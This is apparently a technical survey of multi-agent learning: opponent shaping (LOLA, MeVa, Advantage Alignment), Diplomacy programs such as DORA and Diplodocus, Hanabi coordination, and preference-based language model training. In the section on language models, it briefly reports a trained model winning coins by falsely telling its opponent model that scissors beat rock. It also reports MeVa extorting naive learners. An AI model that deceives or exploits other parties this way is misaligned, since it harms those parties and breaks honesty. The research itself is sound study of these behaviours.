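Piche and colleagues found that models trained on the players' combined points did badly against selfish ones at dividing coins. They measured the same weakness in a second game, where two players split hats, books and balls, and both know how much each player values each item. A fixed program that left each item to whoever valued it more earned 68.3 points a round against a program that always claimed everything, which earned 141.7. When both programs claimed everything, each earned 82.5.

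In *Meta-Value Learning*, Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) raise the more basic objection that rewards for sharing or fairness can produce cooperation "for the wrong reasons". They want players to cooperate only where self-interest justifies it. This aim is sensible for an agent that will meet strangers, but less obviously so for a team with one owner, who has no reason to care which member earns the points.

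### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, keep the selfish reward but change what a player evaluates. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) the first player's expected total payoff. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. Their method, LOLA, adjusts θ₁ to raise

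V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that the second player is about to take to raise its own payoff. This step depends on θ₁, so the first player can influence it. For small steps, the LOLA update is

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ and η are the two players' step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how the first player's payoff changes with the second player's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first player's policy changes the direction in which the second will learn.

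For example, suppose the second player mostly defects, and the first player's probability of cooperating is higher by r after the second has cooperated. By cooperating once, the second player gives up at most 2 points now. In the next round, its chance of getting 5 points instead of 1 rises by r, which is worth 0.9 × 4 × r = 3.6r. If r is above about 0.56, the gain exceeds the loss, and a second player who learns from experience will cooperate more often. If the first player is a LOLA learner, it takes this effect on the second player's learning into account when it adjusts r.

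Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. A policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round and pairs of LOLA learners −1.06. The LOLA learners' play matched tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the naive learners. When the learners had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA's figures fell to −1.17 and 66.4%.

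They also paired different learning rules, with these average payoffs:

| | Second is naive | Second uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **First is naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **First uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

This table describes a game in which the players choose learning rules. LOLA is better whatever the other player chooses, so two LOLA learners are in equilibrium as long as the rules in the table are the only options. A more elaborate rule, which assumes that the other player uses LOLA, brought no advantage, earning −1.17 against a LOLA learner that earned −1.14.

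In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and gain a point for any coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. Naive learners took every coin they could reach. About 80% of the coins LOLA learners picked up were their own colour when they had access to the other player's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer those parameters from the other player's behaviour.

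Whenever two LOLA learners play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each learner tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. It replaces the assumption with one that is consistent for both learners. *LOQA* (2024) instead models the other player as choosing actions according to its Q-values, which avoids simulating that player's parameter updates.

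### A value function for learning itself

LOLA looks one learning step ahead. Cooijmans and colleagues look much further with a method called MeVa. They treat each pair of policies as a position and each learning step as a move, and they define the meta-value of a pair of policies x as

V(x) = f(x) + γV(x′), with x′ = x + α∇V(x).

Here f(x) is each player's expected payoff when the current pair of policies, x, play each other, and x′ is the pair after each player has taken a learning step that raises its own meta-value. The discount factor γ applies to learning steps rather than rounds. In training, the program starts with a pair of policies and updates them for several steps using its current estimate of V. It then moves the estimate for each pair towards that pair's payoff plus the discounted estimate for the next pair.

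A game with two stable outcomes shows the benefit of looking further ahead. Both players prefer the same outcome, but neither can reach it alone. Naive learners end at whichever outcome is closer to their starting point. LOLA reaches the better outcome from only slightly more starting points than naive learners do. With γ above 0.9, MeVa reached it from every starting point that Cooijmans and colleagues tried.

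The players in the left-hand column earned these averages in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The figure for two naive learners comes from Foerster and colleagues, and the rest come from Cooijmans and colleagues.

| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against MeVa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.98 | −1.38 | −2.00 |
| **LOLA** | −1.36 | −1.04 | −1.03 |
| **MeVa** | −0.55 | −1.15 | −1.05 |

Two MeVa players cooperate almost all the time. Against a naive learner, MeVa earns −0.55 and its partner gets −2.00, the same as under mutual defection. Cooijmans and colleagues call this extortion. MeVa cooperates when that is the best it can get, but it can do better against a naive learner. A developer who also wants MeVa to cooperate with weaker partners would have to include that cooperation in the reward.

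The results in Chicken support Stone's worry about two bullies. LOLA beat naive learners, but two LOLA learners averaged −1.64 each, compared with −0.08 for two MeVa players.

MeVa has so far worked only with very small policies. Its value function takes the players' policies as input, and these may be neural networks with millions of parameters. MeVa also requires access to the other player's parameters during training.

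### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way to influence the other player. It uses advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the player's average prospects in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues used for dividing coins, replaces the first player's advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

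A₁(t) + βγ · [sum over earlier rounds k of γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where A₂(t) is the second player's advantage and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the first player's advantages in the last two rounds were +2 and, before that, +1. The sum is 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.61, so the other's advantage gets a weight of 0.9 × 2.61 = 2.35. An action that costs the first player 2 and helps the second by 3 now scores −2 + 2.35 × 3 = 5.05, and the player becomes more likely to repeat it. If the earlier advantages had been −2 and −1, the same action would score −9.05.

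Duque and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that the other player learns to maximize its own payoff and prefers actions with higher Q-values. They show that LOLA's update has a similar form. In a 16-round prisoner's dilemma, their players learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

They also prove that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so it won't pull players out of one, including constant defection. The players need to start out in a direction that leads to cooperation, and the usual way of estimating advantages seems to help. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) attributes part of Advantage Alignment's success to a strong initial bias towards cooperation. In its simulation of investment under climate risk, agents trained with the method shared the cost of reducing the risk and spent mainly at critical moments. Agents trained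 with a standard method spent too much and did not coordinate.

### Cooperation between language models

Language models can learn to defect even though they were trained on a great deal of text about cooperation. Piche and colleagues tested several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They left out the game's name and called the moves A and B so that the models couldn't simply recall the right answer. All the models began with better results than constant defection, but all of them defected after ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded each model for its own points.

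A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 2.96 points a round against copies of itself with Advantage Alignment, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. In the game with hats, books and balls, Advantage Alignment earned 109.8 points against a copy, and the joint result was about 86% of the maximum. It lost narrowly to the program that claimed everything, 82.0 to 86.5. But it also took advantage of the program that always cooperated, beating it 134 to 102.7.

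Besides using the formula, Piche and colleagues had the model play against both current and older versions of itself. Without the older versions, its score with hats, books and balls fell to 82.7, about the same as under constant greed.

A harder test is whether a new learner can find a way to exploit the finished model. Piche and colleagues first trained a Qwen model to maximize its own points against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, run with little reasoning. In this game, a hand of rock, paper or scissors determines which player values the coins more. The learner discovered that GPT-OSS-120B would let it claim the coins by saying that scissors beat rock. When the opponent was a fixed model trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

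*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) changed one language model's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, and trained it to influence the learning of a second model that learned naively. Every run ended in mutual cooperation, with average rewards of 5.88 for the first model and 2.86 for the second. Because of the changed payoffs, these runs don't show that a selfish model would have steered its partner the same way.

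Advantage Alignment doesn't yet transfer easily to other models. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings on Olmo 3, another open model, all three runs broke down and produced garbled text. The method also requires the other player's advantages, but only during training. A developer who trains both players already has them. Two companies whose agents will meet in a market would have to share them or estimate them from the other agent's behaviour.

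## Diplomacy: a position's value depends on how the others play

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same position can be worth 10 or 30 to a player, depending on how the other player responds. This problem arises on a much larger scale in Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. Researchers have measured how much the other players matter by taking a program that learned to value positions while playing with one group and having it play with another.

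Diplomacy is played on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Each player runs one country and starts with three or four centres and one military unit for each. Whoever controls 18 centres wins. Every turn, the players write an order for each of their units and reveal all the orders at once. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit. Support decides most fights because a single unit can't drive out another. Players can support anybody's units, so they need allies even though only one player can win.

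In the full game, players negotiate in private between turns, and their promises aren't binding, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out. Much of the AI research uses the "no-press" version, which has no messages, so players can show their intentions only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit that doesn't need the help.

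### Scoring a draw

Games between experienced players often end in a draw, which happens when everyone still on the board agrees to stop. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, divide a draw according to the square of each player's supply centres. If player i has Cᵢ centres, that player's score is

Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²).

Another common rule splits the draw equally among the survivors. Suppose three players are left with 17, 10 and 7 centres. Their squares are 289, 100 and 49, which add up to 438, so the squares rule gives them 66%, 23% and 11%. Now suppose the second player first captures all seven of the third player's centres:

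| Final centres | Squares rule | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| **17, 10, 7** | 66%, 23%, 11% | 33% each |
| **17, 17, 0** | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |

The leader has 17 centres in both cases. Under the squares rule, the third player's collapse lowers the leader's score by 16 percentage points, so the leader should protect the weakest player. Under the equal split, the collapse raises the leader's score by 17 points. A value function trained with one rule would lead to bad decisions under the other.

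Under both rules, the players' scores always add up to one, so Diplomacy is a constant-sum game. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses Welfare Diplomacy, a 2023 variant that isn't constant-sum. Each winter, players earn points equal to their supply centres minus their units, so a player with six centres and four units earns two points. The game ends after a fixed number of years. All seven players could score well by keeping few units, but none would earn anything if they all kept as many units as centres.

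In the standard game, the constant total is little help, because there are more than two players. Suppose A and B each have a unit next to a province that C defends with one unit:

| | B moves in | B supports A |
|---|---|---|
| **A moves in** | Both attacks fail | A takes the province |
| **A supports B** | B takes the province | Nobody moves |

If A and B both want to weaken C, they must settle on one of two arrangements, like the friends planning their evening out, except that their success harms C. A newcomer used to one arrangement will keep making mistakes in a group that uses the other.

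### How DORA learns its values

Bakhtin and colleagues, at Facebook, wrote a program called DORA that learned Diplomacy by self-play, without any human games. The number of possible moves was the first obstacle. A player can have up to 17 units with an average of 26 legal orders each, and often has more than 10²⁰ combinations to choose from. DORA has one neural network that proposes orders and another that predicts every player's final score. In each position that comes up in self-play, it does the following:

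1. The proposal network suggests orders for each player, and the program keeps up to 50 combinations per player.
2. The value network estimates the scores in the positions that these orders lead to.
3. A no-regret method treats the estimates as the payoffs of a one-turn game and runs for 256 rounds to approximate a Nash equilibrium.
4. The players' expected scores in that equilibrium become the value network's training target for the current position. The proposal network learns to suggest the orders that the equilibrium uses.

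This is a version of Nash Q-learning with neural networks in place of a table. The loss for the value network is

½ [V(s) − r(s) − γ · Σ σ(a)V(s′)]²,

where σ(a) is the equilibrium probability that the players together choose the orders a, and s′ is the position that results. The reward r(s) comes from the rules of the game. With seven players, 50 options each make about 780 billion combinations, so DORA estimates the sum from a sample.

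To see what the target means, suppose one player can attack on the left or the right, another can guard the left or the right, and the value network gives the attacker these scores:

| | Guard left | Guard right |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack left** | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Attack right** | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In equilibrium, the attacker goes left 60% of the time, the defender guards the left 60% of the time, and the attacker's expected value is 0.56. The network's estimate for the current position therefore moves towards that value. But if this defender always guards the left, the position is worth 0.8 to an attacker who knows this.

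The target also depends on which orders the program considers. In one game, an early version playing France had an army in Tyrolia and rated its position too highly. Austria, played by a human, had more than four million legal combinations of orders. Only two would drive the army out and leave it nowhere useful to go, but people soon found them. When Bakhtin and colleagues added the right orders to the list of candidates, France's estimated score fell. DORA now looks for such orders by choosing a random spot on the map, changing the orders of the units around it, and checking whether any of the new combinations beats the current equilibrium. Game theorists call this kind of search a double oracle, which gave the program its name.

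### Strong against one opponent, lost among six

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on France against Austria, a two-player version of the game that uses the full map. They prove that a simplified form of their method, which stores values in a table and considers every legal action, converges to the minimax values of such a game.

Five leading players, including the one ranked first on the site webdiplomacy.net, played 26 games against DORA after as much practice as they wanted. DORA scored 87%. Some of this was luck, because a good player has to choose orders partly at random. To correct for this, the researchers took the value of the orders DORA picked each turn, compared it with the average value of those it might have picked, and subtracted the difference from the result. This lowered the score to 78%, still far above the 50% expected in an even match.

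A program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to beat DORA won about 86% of its games, so DORA wasn't playing a true minimax strategy. But its play was close enough to one to beat the best human players, and it didn't need to be taught how people play.

The seven-player game went very differently. The researchers seated one copy of a program with six copies of another, so the single copy would score 1/7, or 14.3%, on average if the two programs were equally good. SearchBot, an earlier program, learned its policy and values from human games and looked one turn ahead.

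| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| **DORA** | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| **SearchBot** | DORA | 1.1% |
| **DORA, first run** | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| **DORA, second run** | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

SearchBot was nearly wiped out when it played among six DORAs, so DORA was not simply the weaker program. Two runs of DORA that differed only in their random starting points also did badly against each other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs had settled on different equilibria. Each value function was reasonably accurate for games between its own copies but misleading for games with other players.

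They also started self-play from networks trained on human games, which helped, but the benefit shrank as self-play continued. A single copy of the resulting program scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, but only 3.2% among six DORAs. Its score among SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000. In this version, a fixed network trained on human games proposed the orders during self-play. When the researchers let the proposals change as well, the score was below 21%.

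Having more than two players doesn't cause this by itself. Self-play has worked very well in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) gives conditions under which strategies learned through self-play also work against new opponents. Roughly, the game has to be close to a set of separate constant-sum contests between pairs of players. A Diplomacy attack that needs one player's move and another's support doesn't divide into such contests.

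### Diplodocus: a penalty for unusual play

In 2022 a larger team with several of the same people kept DORA's training loop and changed its assumption about the players. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate people's moves. They then gave each player i the utility

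ũᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ is everyone else's, and uᵢ is the player's expected score. The imitation network supplies τᵢ, the probabilities that a person would choose each action. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(πᵢ/τᵢ) over the actions the player takes. It is zero when the player copies the human probabilities exactly, and it grows as the player favours actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

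The policy with the highest utility chooses each action with a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected score. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%. How often the program plays B then depends on how much better B is:

| B's advantage in expected score | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10% | 10% |
| **0.01** | 11% | 23% |
| **0.20** | 45% | nearly 100% |

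The penalty for departing from human habits deals with the problem of choosing an equilibrium. If two conventions work equally well, the program follows the one people use. It departs from human habits only when it expects the gain to outweigh the penalty.

People differ in skill, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't use the same λ for everyone. When their program, Diplodocus, plans a turn, it allows each player's λ to be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it chooses its own orders with a λ of 0.0001, which is almost no penalty. It predicts that the others will play more or less like people and picks the orders that should do best against them.

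The value network's loss is the same as DORA's, with the new equilibrium as σ. The network therefore predicts each player's score if everyone keeps playing like a strong player with human habits. The penalty changes the orders the prediction is based on, but the network still predicts the score.

A simpler approach is to train a program to do as well as possible against the imitation network. Bakhtin and colleagues built one, BRBot. But imitation networks play worse than the people they copy, and a program trained against one learns to rely on its blunders. For example, a player can sometimes hold a line of provinces for the rest of the game by giving exactly the right orders every turn. If the imitation network tends to get those orders wrong, a value function trained against it will overrate the attacker's chances.

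### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The people knew one player was a program but not which one. They earned an hourly wage rather than prizes, which gave them less reason to collude. The two versions of Diplodocus had used different ranges of λ in training, and the "High" version had stayed closer to human play.

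| Program | Average score | Games | Elo rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-High** | 27% | 50 | 1 |
| **Diplodocus-Low** | 26% | 50 | 3 |
| **BRBot** | 23% | 50 | 6 |
| **DORA** | 13% | 50 | 32 |

No person who played more than two games had a higher average than either version of Diplodocus. But the standard errors for the top three programs are about 4 percentage points, and the person in second place averaged 25% over 13 games. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results "do not conclusively demonstrate that Diplodocus outperforms the best human players", or that it is better than BRBot. The contractor who ran the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

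The evidence against BRBot is stronger in games between programs, where there was much more data. Among a varied group of mostly human-like programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, with standard errors of 1 point.

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". One expert noticed that DORA, as Turkey, kept playing as if Russia would not attack, and thought it failed to allow for people's vindictiveness. This fits its training against copies of itself, which would have taken revenge only when it improved their results, so its value function had no vindictive play to learn from. BRBot tried to signal friendship to every neighbour at once, so none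 of them could learn anything from the signal.

### Cicero and DipLLM

When players can exchange messages, a program can hardly do without a model of people. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agents trained from scratch would almost certainly not end up negotiating in English. Cicero, which Meta published in 2022, plays the full game by combining a language model with a planner that stays close to human play. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cicero has 2.7 billion parameters and that its developers used up to 448 graphics processors to generate practice games.

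Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, DipLLM, to play the version without messages. It reads a description of the board and writes orders one unit at a time, so it never has to choose among all the combinations. Its training values came from a search like the one in Diplodocus, anchored to a network that imitates people. In matches among several programs, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8% when neither looked ahead. DipLLM also scored above 14.3% against six Ciceros that did look ahead.

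Xu and colleagues say they used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, though they estimated Cicero's figure from its processor use. They tested DipLLM only against other programs, so its lead over Cicero may not carry over to games with people. Using a language model reduced the training data needed, but DipLLM still learned from values calculated by assuming human-like play.

### Hanabi: one score and still no agreement

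In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the players share a single score, so nobody has to decide whose result counts or how to divide it. The rules also define the result exactly. A value function can still be wrong, but only by mispredicting how the others will play.

Players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about a colour or a number. Three mistakes end the game. Good players use conventions to make a hint mean more than its literal content.

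In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of several methods and then paired them up. An agent's self-play score is its result with the partner it trained with, and its cross-play score is its result with agents from other runs.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **With other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
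| **With a card-prediction task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **With both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In ordinary self-play, one agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run interpreted the same hint as "play your second card". A value function that predicts 24 points is accurate when the first agent plays with its usual partner, but more than 20 points too high when it plays with the agent from the other run.

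Other-play, the remedy Hu and colleagues propose, prevents agents from agreeing on arbitrary choices during training. In their simplest example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, because that earns 1 point with the training partner. But nothing distinguishes the nine, so another run will probably settle on a different one, and two strangers who each choose among them at random score only 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. If both choose the tenth lever, they score 0.9.

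To find such choices, other-play trains an agent with a copy of itself whose view of the game has been scrambled. Instead of the usual expected score J(π¹, π²), it maximizes

the average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ is any relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours. If "red" for one partner may be "blue" for the other, no colour can have a secret meaning of its own. This doesn't rule out every private code. In one run, an agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

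Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents of the same design from other training runs, so scoring well with similar agents did not guarantee scoring well with people.

All of these cross-play tests may overstate how well agents play with unfamiliar partners, because they pair agents from separate runs of the same code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by writing 22 versions of other-play for Yokai, another cooperative game. In 11 of them, the agents learned to play well. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the usual test seems fair, at least for this method and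 game.

A recent result suggests that special methods may often be unnecessary. Many learning methods include a bonus for randomness to keep agents trying different actions. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, raised the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 in ordinary self-play and had the trained agents always choose their most likely action. In two-player Hanabi, the cross-play score rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. With four players, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10. The agents learn not to use secret codes because a partner who often acts at random makes them unreliable.

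Sometimes, though, good play requires a reliable partner. In a small game that Forkel and colleagues analyse, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob wins 10 points for naming it correctly and loses 10 for a mistake. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, but a stranger won't know what the light means. She can also give up points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. If showing the animal takes 3 points, a correct answer leaves 7, and agents trained with enough randomness learn to show it. If it takes 8, a correct answer still leaves 2, but Alice learns not to trust a partner who has been acting randomly, so she ends the game for 1 point. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only with so much randomness that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

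### Is human play the right thing to predict?

Diplodocus did better with people than DORA because it had a model of how people play. But results from Hanabi suggest that the program that predicts people most accurately is not necessarily the best partner for them.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 two-player games from a Hanabi website, and used reinforcement learning to make them more reliable. They then tested other methods by pairing them with these stand-ins. Methods that needed human data could use only 1,858 games. The last column gives the error in predicting people's moves, so lower is better.

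| Method | Score with human-like partners | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning** | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| **Best response to an imitation network** | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| **Other-play** | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| **Imitation plus human-regularized self-play** | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| **Ordinary self-play** | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| **Imitation only** | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The method that predicted people best had by far the lowest score. An imitation network does well in familiar positions but can play very badly in new ones, and in this test three mistakes reduced the score to zero. The best response to an imitation network predicted people very badly but scored 19.41. It had learned what its partner was likely to do and didn't need to play the same way itself.

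Off-belief learning ranked first without using any human games. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) explains that agents at the method's first level use no conventions, and later levels build on that one. In three-player Hanabi, the method also did better than other-play when paired with a program that imitates people. Human players have many conventions, but a hint that someone gives or takes literally is hard to misunderstand.

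The results change with more data. The human stand-ins, trained on over 100,000 games, had the lowest prediction error (0.54) and scored 22.76 with each other. A best response to an imitation network trained on the same games scored almost as high (22.59), even though its moves were much less human-like (an error of 5.00). All these partners were programs, and Dizdarević and colleagues say the results still need to be confirmed in games with real people.

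A program that plays with people should predict their moves as a step towards predicting its own score. In Diplodocus, the value network predicts the score, and the human model only supplies the moves that lead to it. BRBot does this too, but Diplodocus models people as avoiding an imitation network's worst mistakes. For a value function, predicting the other players correctly when their moves strongly affect the score is more important than matching their most common moves.

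A developer also has to ask which people the model describes. The Hanabi games all came from a community with its own written conventions, which a family playing at home may not know. Diplomacy players who know each other hold grudges and keep promises in ways that couldn't appear in the anonymous tournament. And if the other players are programs, it may be wrong to assume that they play like people, as it was for the agent whose training began with human games and which then played against six copies of DORA.

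## Language assistants: evaluating answers by human comparisons

Suppose someone asks a language assistant to write a complaint to their landlord. The letter may be clear and polite but wrong about the law, and the conversation ends without a score. People's judgments serve as the result here, whereas in Diplomacy and Hanabi the rules defined the result and a model of people helped to predict it. Developers usually show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) point out in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that such choices are easier to collect than absolute scores.

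The usual method turns human judges' choices between answers into a score for each answer and trains the assistant to score highly. A newer method makes two assistants compete for the judges' preference. The contest is a two-player constant-sum game, so it has a minimax value.

### Fitting a score to comparisons

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a reward model, a network trained on human judgments to give a single answer a score. It reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a number r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers y to y′:

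P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 2 means 88%. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

The loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the answer the person chose. The loss is 0.11 if P is 90% and 2.30 if P is 10%. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

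The developer then trains the assistant by reinforcement learning. If π is the assistant's policy and μ the model it started from, training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same penalty that kept Diplodocus close to human play. It discourages the assistant from giving answers unlike any that people compared, where the reward model is least reliable. With this penalty, as with Diplodocus, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to μ(y) × exp(r(x, y)/τ).

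A reward model evaluates finished answers, much as a value function evaluates positions in Go. An estimate in Go can eventually be checked against the final score, but developers can check a reward model's estimate only by collecting more human choices between answers.

### Three answers that beat each other

Suppose people compare three answers to one prompt, with the same number of comparisons for each pair.

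| Comparison | How often people prefer the first | Bradley–Terry's best fit |
|---|---|---|
| **A against B** | 80% | 60% |
| **B against C** | 60% | 40% |
| **C against A** | 70% | 50% |

Every prediction is 20 percentage points too low. This happens because the best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each answer's average win rate, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves. A wins 80% of its comparisons with B and 30% with C, an average of 55%. C wins 70% against A and 40% against B, also an average of 55%, and B averages 40%. So A and C get the same score, about 0.41 above B's, even though C beats A 70% of the time. No set of scores could get all three majorities right, because C would have to score higher than A, A higher than B, and B higher than C.

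Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. If one person ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

The scores also depend on how often people compare each pair, even when their preferences stay the same. If they compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A scores about 0.17 more than C. If they compare C with A twice as often instead, C scores about 0.32 more than A.

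Now treat the same percentages as a game. Two players each choose an answer, and each player's payoff is the chance that a judge prefers their answer. The payoffs always add up to 1. If one player always gives A, the other can answer with C and win 70% of the time, and the other two answers have similar weaknesses. The only equilibrium gives A with probability 1/6, B with 1/3 and C with 1/2. Against this mixture, A wins

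1/6 × 50% + 1/3 × 80% + 1/2 × 30% = 50%

of the time, and B and C also win exactly 50%. There is a simple pattern for three answers in a cycle: each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B beats C by 10 points more than an even split, C beats A by 20 and A beats B by 30, which gives 1 : 2 : 3. B has the lowest Bradley–Terry score but still appears a third of the time, because it is the only answer that beats C.

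### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a training method on this game. They replace the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes two answers together as input and predicts how often people would prefer the first. To build it, they start with a language model that can already answer the question "which summary is better?" and train it further on human choices. A preference model can represent a cycle because it doesn't score each answer separately. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, its predictions also wouldn't depend on which pairs people compared.

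The players in the game are two policies, π and π′. P(π ≻ π′) is the average chance that a judge prefers an answer from π to one from π′, and the aim is to find

max over π of (min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)).

By the minimax theorem, a policy that achieves this is an equilibrium strategy, so no other policy can win against it more than half the time.

The preference model, like a reward model, is unreliable far from its training data, so Munos and colleagues add a penalty for drift to both sides:

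P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ μ).

The second player minimizes this quantity, so the plus sign penalizes that player's drift too. The game with these penalties has exactly one equilibrium. If the starting model gives each of the three answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives A 28% of the time, B 24% and C 48%. The penalties weaken the guarantee somewhat, since a policy that always gives C would now beat the equilibrium policy 53% of the time.

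Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps, with a learning rate η:

1. Mix the current policy with the starting model. The mixture m gives each answer a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each answer's chance of beating an answer from the mixture, P(y ≻ m).
3. Set the new policy's probabilities in proportion to m(y) × exp(η · P(y ≻ m)).

Suppose the three answers start out equally likely, η is 1 and τ is small enough to ignore. A and C each beat the mixture 53% of the time and B beats it 43% of the time, so the first update raises A and C to 34% each, favouring the same two answers as Bradley–Terry. But A wins mainly by beating B, which is now rarer, so A's win rate falls to 52.5% in the next round. C's rises to 53.8%, and C moves ahead. As C becomes more common, B wins more often.

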